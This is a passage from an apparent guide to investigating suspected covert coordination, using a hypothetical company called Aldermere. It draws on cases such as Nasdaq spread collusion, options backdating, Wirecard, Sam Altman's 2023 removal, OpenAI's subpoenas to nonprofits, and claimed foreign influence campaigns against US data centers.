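Newspapers reported the finding on May 26 and 27, 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) describes what happened next. On May 27, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began to use odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The same happened in Apple on the next trading day. In Apple and Microsoft, virtually all the dealers changed together.

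The simultaneous change is weaker evidence of an agreement than it looks, because the dealers had all read the same newspapers and may all have feared a lawsuit. The size of the fall in spreads is stronger evidence. The cost of dealing in Microsoft shares did not halve overnight, so it can't have kept the spreads wide.

Other economists disagreed. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (Godek, 1996) attributed the pattern to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favored dealer who promises to match the best price, so a dealer gains little by offering a better one. *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns* (Kandel and Marx, 1997) presented a model in which competition between dealers need not push spreads down to cost, and in which avoiding odd eighths can be a way to coordinate. Godek also argued that the pattern was stable and followed from each stock's economic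 characteristics. But *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks* (Christie and Schultz, 1999) identified 67 stocks whose dealers began using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped, often within a day, which is hard to reconcile with Godek's claim.

The publicity led the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, to investigate. Over more than 18 months, SEC staff reviewed thousands of hours of taped phone calls and hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. In 1996 the SEC concluded that dealers had widely followed a pricing convention that was "not the result of natural economic forces". Under the convention, a dealer whose own spread was 75 cents or more quoted only in even eighths. The SEC said dealers treated this as a professional norm and sometimes enforced it by intimidation, which the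 quotes alone could not have revealed. A new dealer could have learned such a norm without attending a secret meeting, so it is hard to deal with under a law that requires an agreement.

Studies differ on how much the convention cost investors. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, found that when stocks left Nasdaq for other exchanges, spreads fell much further for those that dealers had quoted in even eighths than for the rest. Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, repeated the comparison with 1,044 stocks and traced the difference to a handful of thinly traded stocks with spreads of $1.50 or more, which were riskier for dealers. Benston accepted that traders had scolded one another on tape for "breaking the spread", but noted that the official reports did not include how common such calls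 were.

Neither man was disinterested, since Barclay was a consultant to the investors suing the dealers and Benston had earlier reviewed the original research for the dealers' association. A journal rejected Benston's paper. By then the dealers had settled the investors' lawsuit for more than $900 million. The SEC's inquiry had also led Nasdaq to adopt new trading rules from January 1997 (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003).

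### Stock options with lucky dates

A second discovery concerned executives' stock options, which usually let them buy shares later at the market price on the day of the award. An award is therefore worth more if the price is low that day. In 2005 the finance professor Erik Lie published a study of 5,977 awards to chief executives between 1992 and 2002. Share prices tended to fall just before unscheduled awards and rise just afterward.

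A familiar explanation, which involved no false dates, was that executives knew when good news was coming and arranged to receive their options shortly before it. To test this, Lie separated the part of each share's movement that reflected the whole stock market from the part specific to the company. The market-wide part also tended to be low before awards and high after them. Executives can't know in advance what the whole market will do, so Lie concluded that someone had chosen at least some of the dates afterward, by looking back for a day when the price had been low.

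A change in the law allowed a sharper test. From August 29, 2002, executives had to report option awards within two business days, which left little time to pick a favorable past date. Lie and Randall Heron compared awards before and after the change. The pattern became much weaker, and what remained was concentrated among awards that companies had reported late. Faster reporting should have made little difference if executives had been timing awards around news they knew was coming. Journalists took up the research in 2006, and investigations at more than a hundred companies followed. Many of these companies found false dates in their records and corrected their accounts.

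Backdating was hidden and widespread, but companies could have adopted it without conspiring. They faced the same temptation under the same lax reporting rule, and could have arrived at the practice separately or copied it from each other. If several companies in Aldermere's industry turn out to have hidden the same kind of loss, the board should consider whether shared incentives or copying could explain it before suspecting a secret agreement.

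### Bids that match for innocent reasons

Public agencies use statistical checks called screens to look for signs of rigging in the bids they receive. Identical bids are the obvious sign, but a competent cartel avoids them. Kaplow notes that conspirators more often choose the winner in advance and have the others submit plausible higher bids, as researchers found among highway contractors. Agencies therefore have to look for subtler signs, such as firms taking turns to win. The more patterns they look for, the more innocent bidders will match one.

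*Anomaly Is Not Causation*, an essay on statistical evidence in court, considers two vendors whose bids to maintain an agency's buildings agree on dozens of items. The vendors may have colluded, or they may have used the same estimating software, consulted the same public archive of old bids, or passed on a quote from the same supplier. For example, if only one company in the state can service a certain part of an MRI scanner, every honest bid will include that company's price.

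A shared supplier can greatly change how likely independent bids are to match. Suppose two bids have 40 items each and agree on 24 of them, and that independent vendors would agree on any given item one time in ten. The chance of at least 24 matches is then about 1 in 80 trillion. But if 20 of the matching items are parts that both vendors priced at the same supplier's quote, only four matches remain among the other 20 items. Independent vendors would match on at least four of those about 13% of the time.

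The essay recommends checking whether the matches occur on items the vendor sets freely, such as the profit margin, and whether they recur across contracts. Aldermere's adviser can apply the same checks to the newspaper article and the short seller's report. Both will quote the same figures from the company's filings, so those matches are not evidence of coordination, but a shared arithmetical mistake that appears in no public document would be strong evidence of it.

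### Funds that buy at the same time

Suppose that, in the month before the first resignation, three activist funds (investors who buy shares in order to press for changes) had each bought 3% of Aldermere. US law requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose it publicly. None of the three funds holds that much alone. But if they are acting together to buy, hold or sell the shares, the law treats them as a group, and the group must disclose its combined 9% stake. If the funds had secretly agreed to stay below 5% each, they would be breaking the law.

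The SEC issued guidance on such groups in October 2023, when it also shortened the deadline for initial disclosure from ten days to five business days. Informal concerted action can be enough to form a group, even without an express agreement. Shareholders do not become a group merely by exchanging views about a company or by talking to its management together. The SEC was more concerned about tips ahead of a disclosure. Disclosing a large stake usually lifts the share price. If a fund privately tells another that it is about to disclose one, so that the other will buy beforehand, the two may be a group once the second fund buys.

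Funds can also buy the same shares without any tip. A fund might expect Aldermere's shares to rise 20% if a campaign against the chief executive succeeds and to fall 5% if it fails. With a 10% chance of success, buying loses 2.5% on average, so the fund doesn't buy. Then a well-known activist announces a 6% stake, and the fund raises its estimate of success to 40%. Buying now gains 5% on average, so the fund buys. Its purchase adds a likely vote against the chief executive, which makes the campaign more attractive to the next fund.

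The economists Alon Brav, Amil Dasgupta and Richmond Mathews include another motive in their model of these "wolf packs." Fund managers compete for clients' money, and joining a successful campaign makes a manager look skilled. In the model, this motive can lead several funds to press the same company in parallel without any agreement between them. The model shows that a pack can form this way, but it isn't evidence that any particular pack did.

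The order of purchases would help Aldermere's board choose between these explanations. The activist's announcement gave funds a public reason to buy. Heavy buying in the days before it, when nothing public had changed, needs another explanation, which could be a tip or the funds' own reading of the company's accounts. Disclosure filings may show some of the purchase dates, but the calls and messages that would reveal a tip are in the funds' own records.

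## Following documents, money and witnesses

If one fund tipped off another about its stake in Aldermere, statistics can show at most that the second fund bought at a suspicious time. Evidence of the tip itself would be in someone's messages or memory. Investigators look for it by reading documents, tracing payments and questioning people.

Aldermere's board can order only part of this work. It can search the company's email and laptops, but it has no right to a rival's bank statements, a former director's phone or a reporter's notes. It needs the owner's consent, a regulator or a court to get those, and many countries protect reporters' sources even from courts.

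### Independence and scope

The chief executive should not choose the investigator, because bad bookkeeping is one of the possible explanations and the chief executive may be responsible for it. Usually, a committee of directors with no stake in the outcome hires outside lawyers and accountants, and only that committee receives the findings and can end the work. The company still pays the investigators, and in Otzipka and Volbert's experiment, experts stressed evidence that helped the side that had hired them. The committee should therefore also ask for the best evidence against the investigators' conclusions.

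The committee also has to write down its question in a form that allows for every explanation, such as "How did each of these five events come about, and were the accounts accurate?" If it wrote "Find out who is behind this" instead, it would be assuming that somebody is behind the events.

An inquiry at Wirecard went wrong at this first step. In 2018 company lawyers in Singapore began looking into suspected forgery by finance staff, and an outside law firm found signs of forged and backdated contracts. Pav Gill, one of the company lawyers, has said that Jan Marsalek, the executive responsible for much of the business under suspicion, then took over the inquiry. Marsalek fled when Wirecard collapsed in 2020.

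### Preserving and searching records

Before anyone hears about the investigation, the company should switch off automatic deletion and copy the relevant mailboxes, phones and laptops. Investigators calculate a digital fingerprint of each copy, a number that changes if anyone alters the file, so they can later prove the evidence is intact.

Some messages will already have been deleted. In the fall of 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, sent some of its directors a 52-page memo against its chief executive, Sam Altman. He testified about it under oath before trial in October 2025, in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. The memo survived anyway and became an exhibit. Deleted messages often survive on the recipient's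 device, in a backup or as a screenshot. Even when the content is lost, phone company records may show that two people spoke for forty minutes on the night before a resignation, though not what they said.

Investigators then choose whose messages to search. At Aldermere, these people would include the two directors, but also the chief executive, the finance director and their assistants. Searching only the suspected plotters' messages could reveal a plot but would be unlikely to reveal a problem in the accounts.

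Investigators can't read every message, so they search for names and phrases, which can miss messages where people use nicknames to hide something. One check is to read a random sample of the messages that matched no search term. If a sample of 500 contains nothing relevant, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that at most 0.6% of the rest are relevant. With 200,000 messages still unread, that could mean as many as 1,200 relevant ones, and the only evidence may be in a single message.

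Investigators can also miss a document by not asking for it. Sutskever had written a second memo, about OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. At the deposition, Musk's lawyer complained that nobody had handed it over. Sutskever's lawyer replied that Musk's side had known about the memo and never asked for it.

### Building a timeline

Each document carries metadata, which is information about the file, such as when someone created it and on which machine. If the metadata show that someone started the second director's resignation letter on the first director's laptop two days before either resigned, the directors very probably planned their departures together. The resignation dates alone could not establish this. The directors may still have planned to leave together because the organization's accounts were wrong.

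A timeline can also clear people. If the newspaper first wrote to Aldermere's press office about the bookkeeping nine weeks before the first resignation, the article did not start as a reaction to that resignation.

Metadata can mislead too. Copying a file may give it a new creation date, and a letter typed into an old template may carry the name of whoever made the template. An email sent from New York at 11:30 on Monday night arrives in London on Tuesday morning, so an investigator who mixes up time zones can put events in the wrong order. Important times need a second source, such as a mail server's log.

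Memory is a poor substitute for documents. Sutskever could not remember when a director had asked him for the memo or how often the board had met, though he pointed out that records could settle the number of meetings.

### Tracing payments

In the earlier example, an undisclosed payment from a rival to Aldermere's second director raised the probability of covert coordination to 75%. The next step is to find out what the payment was for. The payment is much weaker evidence if the director signed a consulting contract a year earlier, did the work, and charged what the rival pays other consultants. It is stronger evidence if the invoice is for "strategic advice" and nobody can show that any was given.

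A rival that wanted to buy several hundred social media accounts would probably not pay their operator directly. It might pay an agency, which might pay a subcontractor who doesn't know the client's name. A bank record identifies only the next person in the chain, and identifying the one after that may take another court order, perhaps in another country. Investigators can sometimes trace payments from the accounts to the person who ordered them, which they can't do from similar posts alone, but tracing is slow and may end at a company whose owner is secret.

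Money doesn't prove control. A donor may pay a group because it already does what the donor likes, and the group may never take instructions from the donor. To show that the donor directed the group, the investigator also needs messages or a witness.

### Interviews and the innocent account

Investigators question witnesses separately, on the same day if possible, so that the witnesses can't adjust their stories to match. Investigators ask open questions first and show documents later. If two directors describe a private dinner in the same unusual words but disagree about who else was there, they may have rehearsed part of the story. The disagreement alone is weak evidence, because honest people also misremember such details.

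Even highlighting passages in a document can steer a witness. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer objected that Musk's side had given him highlighted exhibits. Interviewers should also find out what a witness stands to gain. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but his lawyer told him not to say how large it was. He thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, because he didn't know who else it would be. These ties don't show that he lied, and much of his testimony was damaging to OpenAI's chief executive.

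Legal privilege can prevent investigators from learning what a client and a lawyer said in confidence about legal advice, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. A payment doesn't become privileged because the director told a lawyer about it. Investigators should read almost nothing into a refusal to answer on a lawyer's instructions, since innocent people follow those instructions too. Privilege also lets a company keep its own investigation private and publish only a summary, which outsiders can't check.

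Before confronting anyone, the investigator should write down what evidence would have to exist if the innocent account were true. If the first director left because of illness, there should be medical appointments. If the second left for a better job, there should be an offer dated before the resignation. Finding this evidence is as informative as finding a suspicious payment, and an investigator who never looks for it will probably collect only evidence that is consistent with guilt.

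### The removal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The announcement surprised nearly everyone, and within days rumors spread about who was really behind it. Later testimony established that insiders had prepared the dismissal in secret.

Sutskever, who was also a director, said under oath that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman. He would not call this planning, because removal had not been feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. Then several directors left, for various reasons. Sutskever talked to the three remaining independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They asked him for supporting material, and he thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. In the memo he wrote for them, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of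 lying". He kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

The directors coordinated covertly during those weeks, but the board had the authority to dismiss its chief executive and could hardly have debated this in front of him. The directors also acted under their own names once they had decided. No statistical test would have detected their coordination, because it produced no public activity to measure.

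The testimony also bears on a more elaborate suspicion, that a competitor was involved. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about a chain of connections between Toner and Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Toner had been associated with the funder Open Philanthropy, which had been associated with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever also remembered an article Toner published that October as praising Anthropic. He said that on the weekend after the dismissal, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership.

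The merger talks Sutskever described came after the dismissal and ended very quickly, though they may suggest a motive. He did not know which side had made the first approach, and he had heard only speculation about any other contact that month. He was also "very unhappy" about the merger idea, although he had written the case for removing Altman. A rival taking advantage of sudden chaos would explain all of this without any earlier plot.

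The board's evidence included a 52-page memo, and Sutskever said that most or all of its screenshots came from one person, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Murati was also the source for a claim that Altman had been "pushed out" of an earlier job, which she had heard from another executive. Sutskever did not check the claim with that executive. He also didn't speak to several other people the memo named, and said it had not occurred to him. Many of the memo's accusations were therefore less independent than they looked. Sutskever testified that he had fully believed Murati at the time. About one accusation, he said he now realized that he had only thought he knew the facts, and he called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

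Later testimony gave some firsthand support. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Murati's video testimony that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. Former directors testified that they had removed him over concerns about his honesty and candor, and because he resisted oversight. They were defending their own decision, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence than Murati's account of her own experience.

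Employees protested Altman's dismissal, and he returned five days after it. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary saying that the firm had held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale concluded that trust between Altman and the board had broken down. It found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. Sutskever also called the process "rushed". OpenAI did not publish the full report, so readers can't see how the firm weighed Murati's claims against Altman's answers.

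### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Two years later, OpenAI itself suspected covert influence. It had good reason to think Musk wished it harm. He had started a competing company, sued to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business, and made an unsolicited offer of $97 billion for control of it. In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) called the offer a "fake takeover bid" and demanded that his "continued attacks" stop.

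OpenAI went further and asked whether its nonprofit critics were part of the same effort. At least seven of them received subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* lists the San Francisco Foundation, Encode, Ekō, the Future of Life Institute and two others as recipients. The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, also received one. Krietzberg's *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (2025) reports that Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, was served with two in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to him.

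Particle News' *OpenAI’s subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the subpoenas by saying he wanted to know whether newly active critics had coordinated with Musk and who had paid for their campaigns. Kwon also said that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest. She asked for "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and asked whether the backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors.

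The groups denied it. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, wrote that he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him. A group that Musk secretly funded would also have denied it, so the denials are weak evidence. Each denial needs checking separately, since Musk had openly given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But a public gift made ten years earlier is little evidence that he was directing the institute's work in 2025.

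The clues in favor of coordination were weak too. Critics may have become active at the same time because they were all reacting to OpenAI's restructuring, which was new and very large. The San Francisco Foundation, for instance, told NBC News it was concerned about what would happen to charitable assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, but people can support the same side of a lawsuit without meeting.

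OpenAI's weakest clue was that the chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity lived in a house owned by a company whose name, Tesla Place, LLC, resembled that of Musk's car company. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* reports that OpenAI called the chair a "prop" helping to "hide the true identity" of an opponent. The owners of the house, an elderly couple, said they had named the company after the street, which used to be Tesla Street. The Decoder quotes them as adding, "Elon doesn't know anything about it". An investigator could have checked this explanation against an old street map before anyone made an accusation.

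A subpoena was still a reasonable way to ask about money, because only donor records could really answer the question, but the demands went well beyond funding. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his communications with lawmakers and former employees about SB 53, a California law on AI transparency that Encode had helped draft. Johnston said OpenAI demanded all of his group's communications with journalists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Such messages could mention a hidden sponsor, but they would mostly show whom the critics talk to. Kwon denied any intimidation and called the subpoenas an ordinary part of the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us" but wrote of the tactic that "this doesn't seem great". The targets reported practical harm, including insurers that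 refused to cover them.

The trial in the spring of 2026 did not settle whether Musk had funded or directed the nonprofits. The jury found that he had sued too late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Neither that article nor Bloomberg's account of the testimony reports any evidence of such funding or direction, and none is publicly known. The lack of evidence from the trial means little, because a trial about OpenAI's founding promises had little reason to examine other groups' donors. OpenAI's silence is stronger evidence against a payment from Musk, since the company would have had every reason to publicize one, but it is not conclusive, because court orders can forbid the parties to publish what they obtain from each other.

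### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

In January 2026 O'Leary signed a form that disclosed a sponsor, this time OpenAI. The form concerned a dispute over how California should protect children from chatbots. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had proposed a strict ballot measure, and OpenAI had responded with a weaker one that largely repeated existing law. CalMatters (2026) reported that the two had merged their proposals, dropping Common Sense Media's ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. Both organizations announced this openly. A new organization, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, then began asking child-safety groups for support.

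Several of those groups later said they had not known that OpenAI was behind it. The San Francisco Standard broke the story. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* summarizes its report, which called the coalition "entirely funded" by OpenAI. Zukas (2026), in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition*, relays its details about the emails. Together with the official documents, these accounts show where a reader could and could not have learned of OpenAI's role:

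| Date in 2026 | Document | OpenAI's role |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Joint press release about the ballot measure | Named as a supporter of the measure |
| January 22 | Filing with the state | The coalition's full name includes "sponsored by OpenAI" |
| February | Emails to child-safety groups | Only in the fine print of an attached flyer; the emails called the measure "sponsored by Common Sense" |
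| March | Emails and the coalition's website | Not mentioned |

The January 22 filing is OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form California requires from certain companies that sponsor a political committee. The *Limited Liability Company (LLC) Fact Sheet* (2024) from the FPPC, the state's campaign finance regulator, explains that a company can qualify as a sponsor by providing at least 80% of a committee's money, providing nearly all its administration, or setting its spending policies. A reader could therefore infer from the word "sponsored" that OpenAI was deeply involved, but not that it was paying for everything.

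OpenAI disclosed its role to the state, but the people whose endorsement it wanted would have had to search a state website to learn about it, and the emails gave them no reason to. At least two organizations withdrew after finding out. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that the advocate Josh Golin of Fairplay declined to join once he discovered OpenAI's involvement. These decisions are good evidence that OpenAI's role mattered to them. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, even a local television station reported that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, as if the two had been separate.

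There is a partly innocent explanation for the change between February and March. The February flyer promoted a ballot measure, so the law required the fine print. By March the campaign had moved from the ballot to the state legislature, and the emails asked groups to endorse a list of policy principles, so the requirement may no longer have applied. That would explain why someone dropped the fine print, but not why nobody put OpenAI's name on the website. Messages between OpenAI and the public affairs firms that sent the emails would show who decided this and why, but they are private. OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo's questions. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* says that advocacy groups should "be honest about whom they represent" and avoid astroturfing, or passing off a sponsored campaign as a grassroots one.

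A statistical detector would have been little help. It might have flagged fourteen organizations for endorsing the same principles, but the members of any honest coalition do that. The organizations were not conspiring with each other, and the truth was hidden from some of them.

OpenAI subpoenaed private records on thin evidence and has not shown that there was a hidden sponsor. A public form already listed the coalition's sponsor. If an "Aldermere Small Shareholders' Alliance" appears during the crisis, the board should first look up who registered it and what it has filed. This costs almost nothing and harms nobody if the suspicion is wrong.

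### Wirecard's missing money

Wirecard's managers also blamed outsiders, and BaFin acted on the theory that journalists and short sellers were plotting together. A document search could test the accusation. In 2019 the Financial Times hired a law firm, RPC, to examine whether its reporters had colluded with traders, and RPC found no evidence of it. Because the newspaper paid for the investigation, a skeptic could reasonably have wanted more evidence. Munich prosecutors later reached much the same conclusion as RPC.

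The accusation against Wirecard could also be tested, and the decisive evidence was about money. Wirecard said that much of its profit came from partner firms in Asia and that a trustee held the proceeds in bank accounts. In October 2019 its supervisory board commissioned a special audit from the accounting firm KPMG. The following April KPMG reported that it could not confirm that the partners' business for 2016 to 2018 was real, partly because it had not received the documents it needed. Wirecard's management correctly pointed out that KPMG had not proved fraud either. But a profitable company should have been able to produce records of its own income, so the missing records counted strongly against Wirecard.

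In June 2020 the two Philippine banks that supposedly held Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion said the documents showing those accounts were false. The Financial Times reported that EY, Wirecard's regular auditor, had for years relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard instead of asking a bank in Singapore directly whether it held the money.

Aldermere's investigator should therefore confirm the company's cash balances directly with its banks in the first week, without going through the finance department. If the money is missing, the directors' resignations, the newspaper article and the short seller's report will need much less explaining.

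## Measuring what a real influence operation changed

Suppose Aldermere's investigator traces the several hundred new accounts to a rival. The chief executive was right about them, but the board still doesn't know whether the posts influenced any director, customer or shareholder. Wanless (2020) points out in *On Disinformation* that the effects of an influence operation are hard to measure even when the evidence reveals the operation itself.

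### Measures of reach

One measure is the operation's share of the conversation. An operation that wrote 3,000 posts produced 15% of a discussion with 20,000 posts, but only 0.15% of one with two million. Its share of views would be more informative than its share of posts, because many posts have hardly any readers.

Engagement (likes, replies and reposts) is evidence that people reacted to an operation only when it comes from accounts outside the operation, because an operator with 300 accounts can give each of its own posts 299 likes.

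A third measure is how far the operation's content travels. Ben Nimmo, who now leads threat investigations at OpenAI, proposed a scale for this in 2020. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, sorts operations into six categories:

| Category | How far the content has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
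| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media have repeated it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people have repeated it |
| Six | It has triggered a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

Researchers can apply the scale as soon as they find an operation, using evidence that others can check. Brookings, which published the scale, describes it as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the targets' behavior. However, a newspaper can repeat a false story without persuading anyone. Category Six comes closest to a real effect, although an unread post that calls for violence would also qualify.

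The scale also works badly for small audiences. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but misses those that work by building relationships and joining communities. At Aldermere, a fake financial analyst who befriends one director might never get beyond Category One, yet could decide a close vote. The board should therefore ask its directors what they read during the crisis and who contacted them.

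An influence operation can't have caused a change in opinion that happened before it began. It is only one possible cause of a later change, because other events in the same period could also have shifted opinion.

### The claim that China drives opposition to data centers

In 2026 a growing number of Americans objected to new data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI companies depend on. Several investors and officials blamed China. *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR story on Michigan Public, quotes Interior Secretary Doug Burgum calling the opposition "not organic and local" and some of it "foreign-sourced dark money".

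The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) presents the fullest version of the accusation. The institute, which mainly advocates for the cryptocurrency industry, describes three channels of influence: foreign state media, a network of American nonprofits funded by the businessman Neville Roy Singham, and donations from European billionaires.

The first channel exists, but it operates openly. In October 2025 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, under its own name, blamed data centers for rising American energy prices. The institute writes of its own evidence that "none of this is hidden".

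Singham is an American who lives in Shanghai, and the institute says he gave about $278 million to six US nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. It cites a New York Times investigation, which found that groups in his network coordinated and interviewed one another's representatives without disclosing their ties. This is evidence that the groups concealed their ties, but not that Beijing gave them orders about data centers. The institute's own evidence of coordination on AI is weaker. It notes that two of the network's outlets published articles on the same day, which it calls "often the signature of a coordinated messaging operation". But one article was about US limits on China's technology and the other was about AI in the war on Iran, and any two outlets that publish regularly will sometimes publish on the same day.

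The third channel is mostly Swiss and British money. The institute's figure of more than $2 billion covers American advocacy groups in general. For 12 groups that actively oppose data centers, the institute cites $39 million in total from foreign donors, about 2% as much, and the donors may have meant much of that for other causes, such as climate policy. The institute also finds it suspicious that a bill to halt data center construction appeared 107 days after more than 230 organizations had demanded one, but those organizations coordinated openly by signing a public letter.

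Members of Congress repeated the accusation. In June 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing. On June 10 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate, in a letter released by his office (*Cotton to DOJ*, 2026). He wrote that "various investigations have found" the Chinese government to be the Singham network's "ultimate paymaster". The Bitcoin Policy Institute had attributed the phrase "ultimate paymaster" to a Delhi police charge sheet, which is an accusation in one case. A House letter of July 21, released by Representative Gooden's office (2026), relied on the institute's report and one from OpenAI. The letters are reasonable requests for an inquiry, but they add little evidence because they mostly repeat the institute's claims.

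Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* lists social media examples from industry groups: accounts based in South Asia, Africa and Poland, and two Facebook pages called "Indiana Life" and "Kansas Life" that are run from Bangladesh. None of these is based in China. "Indiana Life" has a real audience of 44,000 followers and misleads them about where it is run. Its owner may just want the traffic, as many bot operators do. The industry groups admitted that they could not say precisely how many of the posts against data centers came from China or its proxies.

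Some accusers treated the opposition's success as proof that the influence had worked. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Foreign influence operations are fueling the anti-data center movement* (2026) says the operations "have proven effective" because activists blocked about $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. The article thereby credits foreign governments with everything 142 activist groups achieved.

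The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Anatomy of a Psy-op* counts 21 campaigns against data centers by the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small American party with ties to Singham-funded groups, and associates them with ten moratoriums, one ban and four abandoned projects. But the institute had counted at least 54 local moratoriums by May, so most had no such campaign behind them. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, accepts that these groups helped to block projects in one or two places, alongside many angry residents. To estimate the party's effect, researchers would have to compare similar towns with and without its campaigns.

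### The accounts that investigators found

There was also a covert Chinese operation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) reported that the company had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts. Users in one cluster asked ChatGPT in Chinese for English comments and cartoons that blamed data centers for high electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans then posted these on X with links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thought the users probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The other cluster mostly attacked US tariffs and technology policy.

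OpenAI placed the tariff campaign in Category One. It did not assign the data center campaign a category, but found no "meaningful breakout beyond its own activity". Nimmo told reporters that the debate already existed and that "we didn't see any signs that they succeeded". This finding is more credible because OpenAI needs data centers and would have gained from showing that foreigners had created the opposition.

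X made its announcement on August 27. The 200 relevant accounts made up 0.1% of the bot farm it had found. TechRadar noted that X did not say who ran the farm, what connected it to China or how many people had seen the posts. X's owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that depend on data centers.

Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher who checked the claim, noticed an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", in X's screenshots and searched for it in a Clemson archive that keeps data from suspended accounts. According to Stan, he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted only two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill said no real humans saw these posts about data centers.

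His data support a slightly weaker conclusion. People can read a post without reacting to it, and a search for one hashtag would miss any accounts that never used it. Still, X's own announcement had 3.2 million views within days. Even if each of the 90 posts had reached 1,000 people, the announcement would have had about 35 times as many views as all of them together.

OpenAI and X probably found the same campaign, or overlapping parts of it. OpenAI's report mentions the same hashtag, the same story about a power grid operator's auction, and similar cartoons, and the NPR story carried by Michigan Public dates the activity to the same winter. Treating the June and August announcements as separate operations would probably count one operation twice.

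The publicity also should not count as spread or raise the operation to Category Six. Newspapers covered the accounts and members of Congress wrote letters about them, but these journalists and politicians had heard about the accounts from the companies that exposed them. They were repeating a warning about the posts rather than the posts' message.

Appearing in an operation's posts is also poor evidence of taking part in it. The accounts had shared an article from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news site. Its publisher told the Free Beacon that he had not paid for the promotion and didn't know who ran the accounts (*Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*).

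Alethea, a company that sells intelligence about online threats, found foreign activity on a wider scale when it studied Russian, Chinese and Iranian content from the first half of 2026. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) found that nearly every example translated, reposted or commented on work by American journalists and researchers, often for readers outside the United States. Alethea had warned that such activity could lead to "stalled permits", but told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact". No larger covert operation against data centers was publicly known by early December.

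### Whether opinion moved first

Three pairs of polls show opinion turning against data centers:

| Poll | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia: support for new data centers | 69% in 2023 | 35% in April 2026 |
| Heatmap: registered voters on a data center near them | Evenly split in August 2025 | 21% in favor and 71% against in May 2026 |
| University of Pennsylvania: opposed to new ones in their area | 49% in February and March 2026 | 61% in August 2026 |

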